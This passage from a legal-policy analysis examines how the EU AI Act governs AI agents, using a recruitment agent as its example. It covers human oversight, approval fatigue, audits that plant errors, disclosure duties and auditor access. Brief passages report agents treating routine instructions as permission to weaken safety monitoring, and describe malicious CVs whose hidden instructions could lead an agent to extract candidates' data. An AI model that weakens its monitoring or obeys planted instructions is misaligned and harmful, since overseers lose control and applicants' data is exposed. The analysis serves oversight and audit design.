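3. People cannot pay that attention at the speed at which agents work.

If all three are true, an employer cannot have both a useful agent and effective oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues support much of this argument. They write that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, and that Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, add that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, whereas controlling agents depends on infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. This criticism is a little unfair, since Article 12 requires logging and Article 14 lets providers build technical measures into the system.

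The first premise is broadly right. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic develops agents and uses them heavily, so agents probably do much less of the work at most other employers. An agent can also save work while people stay involved. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them.

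The second premise depends on which actions count as consequential. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports the main reply to the argument, that people can reserve their attention for irreversible or high-impact actions. The reply also fits Article 14, which requires proportionate oversight but not approval of every step.

But the 0.8% figure may not apply to hiring. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo, and Claude often had little context for judging them. Someone also has to identify the consequential actions correctly, and a harmful action can look routine. For example, if the agent misreads a date in a CV, it may record five years of experience as one, and the resulting rejection will look justified.

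### 400 applications a day

The third premise depends on how many actions people must check and how long each check takes. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications a day, and its recruitment agent takes 12 actions on each, such as opening the CV, extracting qualifications, saving a score and writing to the candidate. Reviewing a day's 4,800 actions at 20 seconds each would take about 27 hours. In the same time, recruiters could spend four minutes reading each application themselves. Having people approve every action would therefore remove most of the reason for using the agent.

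If the agent proposes to reject 360 of the candidates and a recruiter reviews only those rejections, the review takes two hours at 20 seconds each. That is enough time to check that each email is going to the right person, but probably not to judge whether the rejection is fair. If the recruiter reads each application for three minutes, the review takes 18 hours, which is still more than two full-time recruiters can do in a day.

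The employer could divide the rejections further. Perhaps 240 of the candidates lack a licence that the job legally requires, which a recruiter can confirm in 20 seconds each. The other 120 would get three minutes each. Checking them all would then take 7 hours and 20 minutes, about one person's working day. So the third premise is true of only some ways of organising oversight, and the employer has to work out whether it is true of its own.

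Reviewing only the rejections would leave 4,440 of the day's actions unchecked, and it would miss several kinds of error:

- The agent puts a weak candidate on the shortlist, who takes a better candidate's place.
- It ranks someone so low that no recruiter opens the file.
- It leaves a qualification out of its summary, and the recruiter reads only the summary.
- It sends a CV to the wrong address while doing something other than rejecting a candidate.
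- Each rejection is defensible, but one group of applicants does worse overall.

Most of these problems do not require more approvals. The email tool could refuse to send CVs outside the company, and recruiters could read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week. Comparing outcomes between groups every month would help with the last problem, if the employer may lawfully use the necessary data.

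### How well people check an agent's work

People who have enough time to review may still not use it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as including a tendency to discount information that contradicts the system. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Unlike automation bias, which a recruiter can show on the first application of the day, approval fatigue builds up over many requests until people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) cites this problem to explain why the company looked for an alternative to constant prompts.

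Much of the recent evidence comes from programming. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may think harder about a plan than about one of many commands, but plans may also give them more to disagree with. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

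An experiment described in the same article avoids this difficulty. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier for destructive or irreversible actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

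The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the automated check its default. Willison (2026), a programmer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constant approval, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. An employer could use such a check to decide which actions a recruiter should see, but it could hardly replace the recruiter, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons.

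Subtle defects are harder for human overseers to catch than obvious dangers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who were better at Python did better, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

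Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code, so the length of a review does not prove its quality. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure, though the samples are small. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

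A better interface may not be enough to make oversight effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A provider that relied on user satisfaction as evidence that oversight was effective could therefore be misled.

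Hiring often involves judgement calls with no single right answer, and people may follow an agent on these more than they realise. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to assess a policy with an AI agent's help. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

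Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not making mistakes, but the result still matters for oversight. When an agent slightly prefers one of two equally good candidates, the recruiter who makes the final decision may nearly always choose that candidate and sincerely describe the choice as independent judgement.

Long-term effects are less certain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. For example, a recruiter who only approves rankings may get worse at reading CVs. The experiments above were too short to test this.

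### What an audit could test

An auditor could begin with the workload. If a recruiter approved 360 rejections in 20 minutes, each took just over three seconds, and the recruiter cannot have read the applications. The auditor should also check whether recruiters see the original CV, whether they may overrule the agent without asking a manager, whether a daily target discourages them from doing so, and who can switch off the approvals. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

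The auditor can compare how often different reviewers intervene, and at what times of day, but these rates are hard to interpret on their own. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an auditor would need to know the reasons for interventions as well as the rate.

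The most direct test of human oversight is to plant errors and see whether reviewers notice them. For the recruitment agent, the auditor could add fictitious applications from well-qualified people and have the system propose to reject them. Some errors should be subtle, and some should come late in the day. Reviewers should not know when to expect them, and no real candidate should lose a place because of the test. The auditor also needs to plant enough errors to expose a reviewer who misses only a few. A reviewer who misses one error in ten has a 35% chance of catching all of 10 planted errors (0.9<sup>10</sup>), but only a 4% chance of catching all of 30 (0.9<sup>30</sup>). Spreading the 30 over several weeks would keep the test from making reviewers unusually alert.

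The auditor can create a harmless fault and time how long people take to notice it, how long they then take to press stop, and how long the agent continues after that. If the agent spreads its 4,800 daily actions over eight hours, it takes one every six seconds, so a five-minute delay allows 50 more. If it handles the whole day's applications in one hour overnight, the same delay allows 400. Stopping the agent must also halt queued emails and any other agents it has started.

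Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent which has taken irreversible actions may have no safe state to return to. An employer can sometimes create one by delaying the action. If the mail server holds every rejection email for 24 hours, a recruiter who discovers a fault can still cancel the emails from the past day.

The agent should have no control over its stop procedure or monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An auditor should therefore check the agent's permissions on the systems used to stop and monitor it.

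The Act sets no pass mark for any of these tests, so the employer and the auditor should agree on one beforehand. They could usefully compare the results with those of the same recruiters screening similar applications without the agent. If the recruiters wrongly reject one qualified candidate in twenty when working alone but one in eight when reviewing the agent's proposals, their oversight is not making up for the errors the agent introduces.

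## What the Act requires to be disclosed, and to whom

An auditor needs to know what an agent can do and how it is set up before running tests, such as planting errors for a recruiter to find or timing how long a stop button takes to work. The provider knows most of this, and the Act requires it to share different parts with different people. A candidate learns that an AI system is involved, an employer receives instructions, the public can read a database entry, and authorities can demand almost everything. The Act gives private auditors no access of their own, so they depend on what the client holds or what is public.

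The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties specific to high-risk systems will apply to a recruitment agent from 2 December 2027.

### People who deal with an agent or are affected by it

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission lists AI agents among such systems, along with chatbots and avatars. The duty applies whether or not the agent is high-risk, but there is an exception if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. People must get the information no later than their first interaction with the system.

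If a recruitment agent writes to candidates about interview times, its first message to each should disclose that it comes from an AI system. If the agent only drafts the message and a recruiter reads and sends it, the agent probably does not interact with the candidate directly. An employer can switch between these arrangements by changing one permission, so an auditor cannot check compliance from the provider's documents alone.

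According to the European Commission's summary, Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It requires deployers to tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and unreviewed AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. A mark could help an auditor establish that software wrote a rejection email, but it would not show who approved the email.

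Article 26(7) also requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 26(11) covers job applicants, who are not yet workers. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises it as requiring deployers to inform people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them. This duty also applies to Annex III systems that only assist with a decision, so an employer must still inform applicants when a recruiter makes the final choice. Neither paragraph requires the employer to tell applicants whether a person read their application.

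Article 86 gives a rejected candidate the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of what part the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The candidate must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it.

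A candidate might learn, for example, that the agent ranked all the applications, that the recruiter opened the top 40, and that a missing licence counted against them. Article 86 does not entitle them to the log or a list of the agent's tools. The employer may have trouble explaining the ranking, because it did not build the agent and knows only what the provider has told it.

The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article probably has no effect until December 2027, when the high-risk classification it depends on starts to apply to Annex III systems.

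### The instructions a deployer receives

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them;
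- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where relevant, how the system performs for particular groups, what input data it needs, and how to interpret and explain its output;
- changes that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures;
- the computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates;
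- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

None of these items mentions an agent's tools, its permissions or the points at which it waits for approval. Instructions would still be hard to call complete if they left out that the agent can write to the applicant database, because the article requires "the characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", and the ability to change records seems to belong there. But a provider could read the whole phrase as being about performance, and describe only how accurately the agent ranks CVs.

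The duty to report test results has a similar weakness. The provider must state an expected level of accuracy, which for a recruitment agent might be how often its shortlist matches that of experienced recruiters. An auditor would also want to know how often the agent acted outside its instructions during testing. This figure could count as a known risk, but the article does not explicitly require it.

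### The public database

Before marketing an Annex III high-risk system, its provider must register it in an EU database under Article 49. Article 71 makes most of the database public. The provider's entry, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out, covers:

- who the provider is, what the system is called, whether it is still on the market and in which countries;
- the intended purpose, and the components and functions that the system supports;
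- a "basic and concise" description of the data it uses and its operating logic;
- any certificate from a notified body, and the provider's declaration that the system conforms to the Act;
- the electronic instructions for use.

The last item, the required instructions for use, is the most valuable to an outsider. If an employer uses an AI agent for recruitment, anyone will be able to read the same instructions as the employer, including the agent's expected accuracy and the oversight measures. A trade union or a rejected candidate could then compare the measures the provider prescribed with what the employer does.

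The database may not show which employers use the agent. Only deployers that are public authorities, or that act for them, have to register their use. Their entries summarize their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and, where applicable, on data protection. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, other deployers may register voluntarily. Private employers have little reason to do so.

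The public can see much less about some high-risk systems. Under Article 49, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even in that section, providers do not have to describe the system's operating logic or supply its instructions for use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. High-risk agents in regulated products, such as medical devices, do not have to be in the EU database unless they also have an Annex III use.

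The *Digital Omnibus on AI* shortened the entry for agents that claim the exemption for minor tasks. The provider no longer has to summarise why its system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available, both of which were required by the earlier text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*. The provider still has to state which exemption it relies on, so a reader can learn that an interview scheduler is said to perform "a narrow procedural task" but not why the provider thinks so. The entry does not include instructions either. Dropping the summary saves the provider perhaps a paragraph of writing, but it removes the part of the entry that an outsider could most easily have challenged.

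### What authorities can demand

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it markets a high-risk system, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For an agent, the most useful are:

- how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems;
- its architecture and main design choices, what it is meant to optimise, and which third-party tools or pre-trained systems went into it;
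- the provider's assessment of the human oversight needed;
- the testing procedures, data and metrics, with test logs and reports that the people responsible have signed and dated;
- the cybersecurity measures;
- the risk management system, the changes made during the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

A full account of the recruitment agent under these headings would contain most of what an auditor wants. It would show that the agent connects to an email account and an applicant database, though Annex IV does not expressly require the provider to state which operations the agent may carry out in each. The documentation also describes the agent as it was sold, so it might not show that an employer later let the agent delete applications.

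Smaller companies may supply the same elements in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission must create. The amendment extended this option from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. Many firms that build agents are small, so the form will largely determine how detailed their files are.

Authorities can obtain this material under Articles 21 and 74. Article 21 requires the provider to answer a reasoned request with everything needed to show that the system complies, and with the automatic logs under its control. Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where they need it for their tasks. Under Article 74(13), they can also access the source code if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have already exhausted tests and checks based on the data and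 documentation, or found them insufficient.

These powers work better on a company that trained its own system than on one that built an agent on someone else's model. The recruitment agent's provider can hand over the code that carries out tool calls and checks permissions, which may be what an auditor most wants to see. But the provider does not have the model's training data, and a model's weights are not source code in the ordinary sense. Article 75(3) partly fills this gap. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information.

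When the AI Office supervises an agent, it has the same powers as a national authority and some additional ones. Under the new Article 75a, set out in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it can seek information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by binding decision. It can also order a company to give access to its system and explain it, or to retain data. A retention order could preserve logs that the company would otherwise delete after six months.

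The amendment also changed how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents under the Act. They now request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body that suspects a ranking agent of discrimination therefore depends on how quickly that authority acts, although the equality body can still use any powers it has under other laws to ask the employer directly.

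### Qualified transparency

Authorities can see more than the public partly because Article 78 requires them to protect confidential information. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale called this kind of disclosure "qualified transparency", in which an expert body gets full access to a system on the public's behalf and keeps the company's secrets confidential. Söderlund (2025) argues in *High-risk AI transparency?* that the Act puts this idea into practice.

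In Söderlund's account, the body needs technical and social expertise, independence, and the power to impose sanctions, as well as access. She cites Pasquale's example of a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into whether Google favoured its own services in search results. The agency closed the inquiry with a short statement that gave the public no detailed reasons. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

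On this view, the Act's main strength is that a provider cannot withhold documents from an authority by calling them trade secrets. EU trade secrets law allows other laws to require disclosure to authorities in the public interest, and the Act contains such requirements. Earlier rights were weaker in this respect. Under data protection law, for example, people can ask for information about automated decisions, but companies can invoke trade secrets to limit what they disclose.

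Söderlund suggests that the Act may reduce what companies can claim as secret, because information that a standard requires them to disclose would no longer be protected. This seems too optimistic. A published standard reveals what kind of information a company must record, but competitors still do not learn the information itself if the company gives it only to an authority bound by confidentiality.

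She also identifies several limits. Authorities decide for themselves whether to investigate. They may lack money and staff, as data protection authorities have, and differences in funding between countries may make enforcement uneven. Few systems will face an outside check before sale. Recruitment agents will face none, because their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An authority may therefore not open the file until a candidate has complained.

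Her last concern is that full access may not bring understanding, since even developers cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches its outputs. This is a serious obstacle to finding out why an agent ranked one candidate above another, but it matters less for many questions about agency. For example, an inspector does not need to understand how the model works to see in the email tool's settings that the tool accepts any outside address.

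More fundamentally, qualified transparency helps only those whom the authority chooses to help. Neither an employer deciding whether to buy an agent nor an auditor the employer hires can see the test reports that the provider would have to give an inspector.

### From the model maker to the agent's provider

The provider may itself know too little about the underlying model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into companies that provide general-purpose models, those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products, and deployers. The provider of a recruitment agent is usually an integrator, so the quality of its documentation is limited by the information it receives from the company that made the model.

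Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, the technical means needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

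The minimum information that a model's maker must give an agent's provider does not include evaluation results. Makers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluations in detail, but that documentation is for the AI Office. An agent's provider can argue that it needs some results to understand the model's limitations, since it can hardly judge the risk from instructions hidden in CVs without knowing how often the model follows such instructions. The model's maker can reply that it has met the minimum and that the rest is confidential, because Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects trade secrets.

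For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the agent's provider and anyone who supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the components listed, alongside tools and services, so the duty now clearly covers the model's maker as well as the vendor of the calendar or email tool. Breaches of this duty can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

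Written agreements work well when an agent's suppliers are fixed, but less well when the agent finds and connects to new tools while it runs, because the provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it has not yet chosen. The provider could limit the agent to approved tools, which would also make the agent easier to audit.

The European Commission's *Article 25* exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but not those who publish general-purpose models. Article 53(2) releases the makers of most open-source models from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b). A company that publishes such a model may therefore owe no standard documentation, yet still be expected to reach an agreement with every high-risk provider that downloads it, including providers it may not know about.

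Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of divided responsibility. For example, a model's maker might disclose that the model sometimes obeys text in documents, and an email vendor might disclose that its tool can send attachments anywhere. Even if both disclosures are accurate, someone still has to notice that these behaviours together allow a malicious CV to extract other candidates' data. The Act gives that job to the provider of a high-risk system, who must manage the risks of the whole system. The criticism has more force for agents that are not high-risk, because the Act gives no company that duty for them.

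### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a company other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that turns a general office agent into a tool for ranking applicants would become the provider of that tool. It would then need to produce the technical documentation in Annex IV for an agent it did not build.

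The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but where relevant it must still give the new provider documentation, a warning about known failure modes, and access for testing. If it does not, it can now face the same fines as for a breach of Article 25(4). The duty remains subject to trade secrets law.

These rights are valuable to an auditor because known failure modes rarely appear in sales material, and testing access would let the employer's auditor check the agent directly. But the original provider does not have to give any of this help if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement can therefore keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category and also free its provider from helping a customer who ignores it.

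A good argument for the opt-out is that a company selling an agent for booking travel should not have to share its files with every customer who decides to use it for hiring. The opt-out may also prevent misuse, since an employer that cannot obtain the information cannot complete the documentation, and so cannot lawfully use the agent for hiring. It will not prevent misuse where the employer does not realise that it has become a provider, because the employer will then use the agent to rank applicants without anyone having prepared the documentation.

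The exception seems to fit only the third situation. A provider whose agent is already high-risk cannot sensibly forbid customers to turn it into a high-risk system, so it should still have to cooperate with a company that rebrands or substantially modifies it. Read literally, however, the exception sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents.

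### What companies disclose without a duty

Until the high-risk duties apply, outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues presented at the 2026 FAccT conference, surveys what companies published about 30 agents. To be included, an agent had to be sufficiently autonomous and general, prominent in the market or with the public, and available for ordinary users to try. Twelve were chat products with tools, five were browser agents, and 13 were agents that automate business workflows.

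For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including the company behind it, its technical design, its autonomy and user controls, how it interacts with websites and other software, and its safety testing. They used public information and asked the developers for corrections.

Companies disclosed much less about safety than about features. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of these had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, which results for the underlying model do not replace.

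Someone may have tested an agent without publishing the results, and companies may show business customers more than they show the public. The sample also covers prominent products, so it cannot show what smaller firms typically disclose. Still, it is good evidence that an outside auditor could not have relied on voluntary disclosure at the end of 2025.

### What an auditor needs and who receives it

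The table compares five things an agency audit needs with what the Act will require for a high-risk recruitment agent. The public column contains more than one might expect because the instructions for use go into the EU database.

| Needed for the audit | Employer | Public | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | General capabilities, with no express mention of tools | The same instructions, plus components and functions | How the agent interacts with outside software |
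| Permissions | No express duty | No express duty | Only as far as they affect compliance, for example cybersecurity |
| Autonomy settings | The prescribed oversight measures | The same measures | The provider's assessment of the oversight needed |
| Test results | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The same figures | Test logs, signed reports and data sets |
| Incident history | Known circumstances that may create risks | The same description | Reports of serious incidents |

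Permissions are the clearest gap in the Act's disclosure requirements, but an auditor who works for the employer can often fill it. The employer grants the agent access to its mailboxes and databases, so the employer's administrators can list what the agent may read and change. They cannot always see permissions that the provider controls, such as whether the agent may call an outside service or start other agents, so a contract would have to cover those.

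Autonomy settings also differ between workplaces. The provider's instructions might require a recruiter to approve every rejection, while the employer has switched that approval off. The auditor then checks the employer's system against the provider's documents.

Test results and incident details are harder for an employer to obtain on its own. It could run its own tests on the agent, but it could not easily reproduce months of work by the provider, and it has no way to learn what went wrong at other customers. The Act does not require the provider to give customers a list of past incidents. If the agent sent one firm's applications to the wrong address, the next firm may receive only a general warning about misdirected emails.

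Almost the whole table would be empty for an agent that is not high-risk. The Act does not require instructions, a technical file or a public entry for the coding agent that can delete a customer database. A buyer can still ask for all of these in a contract, but a small company has little power to insist.

### The case for confidentiality

There are good reasons not to publish everything. Söderlund accepts that competitors could copy an algorithm a company had to reveal, that users could manipulate a system whose workings they knew, and that disclosure could expose people whose data was used for training. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Söderlund also points out that companies have used secrecy to hide unrepresentative data, programming faults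 and discrimination.

These reasons apply to some items in the table more than others. A list of tools is rarely secret, since customers see the agent open the calendar and send the emails. But the developer's detailed instructions to the model may have taken months to refine, and a competitor who saw them could easily copy them. An auditor who needs the instructions could read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion.

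Security is a better argument against publishing permissions. An attacker who knows that a firm's agent can send attachments to any address has a reason to try a malicious CV. But the attacker might discover this by experiment, and the firm would be safer if it limited the addresses. The employer's auditor needs the exact permissions, but for the public it could be enough to describe the kinds of action the agent can take and which of them need approval.

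Applicants who knew the exact weights in a ranking could game it by filling their CVs with the right words, although telling them that a job requires a licence does no harm. Providers could also train an agent on known test cases, so that it passes the audit but fails on new cases. An auditor should therefore keep the test cases secret but publish the method, the version tested and the results.

Protecting trade secrets and security does not justify withholding whether an outside party has tested the agent, when, and on which version. A competitor could not copy anything from this information, and it would be of little use to an attacker. The public could not find it for 23 of the 30 agents in the 2025 index.

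## Who could audit an agent, with what access and independence

Before a recruitment agent goes on sale, its provider must check it against the Act, but no outsider has to read the technical documentation or run the agent. Article 43 assigns most Annex III systems to internal control, which Annex VI sets out in three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match that documentation. After these steps, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

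According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside checks, at least for an initial phase, because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety and other high-risk systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend these checks to more Annex III systems through secondary legislation, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

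While the Act was still a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) interpreted it in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although the proposal rarely used the word. They define auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms, which is broad enough to include a provider's check of its own agent. They thought the proposal was a good starting point, but wanted lawmakers to turn its vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards around internal checks. Lawmakers have since left most of the criteria to technical standards, and providers of recruitment agents will still do their own checks.

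Under internal control, the provider chooses the tests and checks the agent against general requirements before sale. An outside auditor working for an employer would instead examine the agent as installed, and could test a specific claim, for example that the agent never sends a rejection without approval.

### When a notified body has to check

Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by a notified body. If the provider has applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it generally needs a notified body. An agent that uses faces to track people across cameras could therefore need an outside check that a recruitment agent does not. If the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

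The option of internal control depends on standards, most of which do not exist yet. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, approved the first, EN 18286, in June 2026 (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). It covers the provider's quality management, including how the provider organises risk management and human oversight. Separate standards are meant to cover the requirements for the system itself. Unless those standards arrive in time, providers of biometric systems will have to use notified bodies from December 2027.

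Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and its technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, once it has exhausted other reasonable ways of verifying compliance. Later, it periodically audits the quality management system. This assessment would suit an agency audit quite well if the body also examined the agent's tools and permissions.

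For regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that procedure must also cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the provider's quality management. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party check by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer can now skip that check only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy maker could therefore follow the standards for the toy itself and still need a notified body, because standards for the high-risk AI system inside it are missing.

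The amendment named agentic AI among the technologies for which a body can seek designation, but few agents will need such a body. Providers of agents for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking all use internal control, so a designated body would have no formal role in checking these agents, however much it knew about agents.

### Too few bodies

When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in 2025, it cited delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, also feared that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. After lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for products by a year, Team-NB objected that this did not make up for almost two years in which legislators had done little to set up designation procedures.

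The testing company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (*Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, 2026). DEKRA says it is the first body with such an accreditation under the Act. Accreditation attests to a body's competence, but a national authority must still designate the body and notify the Commission before it can act as a notified body.

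Under the amendment, bodies that already assess regulated products can submit a single application and undergo a unified assessment, where the product law provides for this. They can assess high-risk AI under their existing status if the authorities have checked certain points, including their independence and expertise, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This should help with medical devices, but it will not produce outside auditors for hiring agents, because the Act creates no demand for them.

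### Internal, hired and unconnected auditors

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of audit by the auditor's relationship to the system's developer. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the developer pays a contractor, such as an accounting firm, to examine it. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the developer; such auditors can include regulators, journalists, researchers and campaign groups.

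An auditor hired by an employer is hard to classify under this scheme. It is independent of the company that built the recruitment agent, so it has no obvious reason to favor the product. But if it also examines whether the employer's recruiters read applications before rejecting people, it is assessing its own client. The audit report should therefore state the auditor's relationship to both companies.

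Hartmann and colleagues also distinguish audits by their aims. A conformity assessment checks whether a system complies with a law or standard, while researchers and campaign groups usually look for harm. Hartmann and colleagues cite a system used in Rotterdam to detect welfare fraud, which often flagged immigrants as fraudsters. An agent could have every document the Act requires and still treat one group worse, so an audit for harm could find problems that a conformity assessment misses.

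### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, including documentation, data and internal evaluation results.

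The table applies these levels to the recruitment agent. The third row adds interviews with staff, and the last row covers access that is especially important for agents.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit test applications and observe the results | Does the ranking change when only the candidate's name changes? |
| Model internals | Read activations, steer or retrain the model | Does the model represent a candidate's age even when its answer does not mention it? |
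| Documents and staff | Read design files and test reports, question the engineers | Did the provider know that the agent sometimes confuses two candidates? |
| The installed system | Inspect tools, permissions, settings and logs | Can the agent send a rejection that nobody has approved? |

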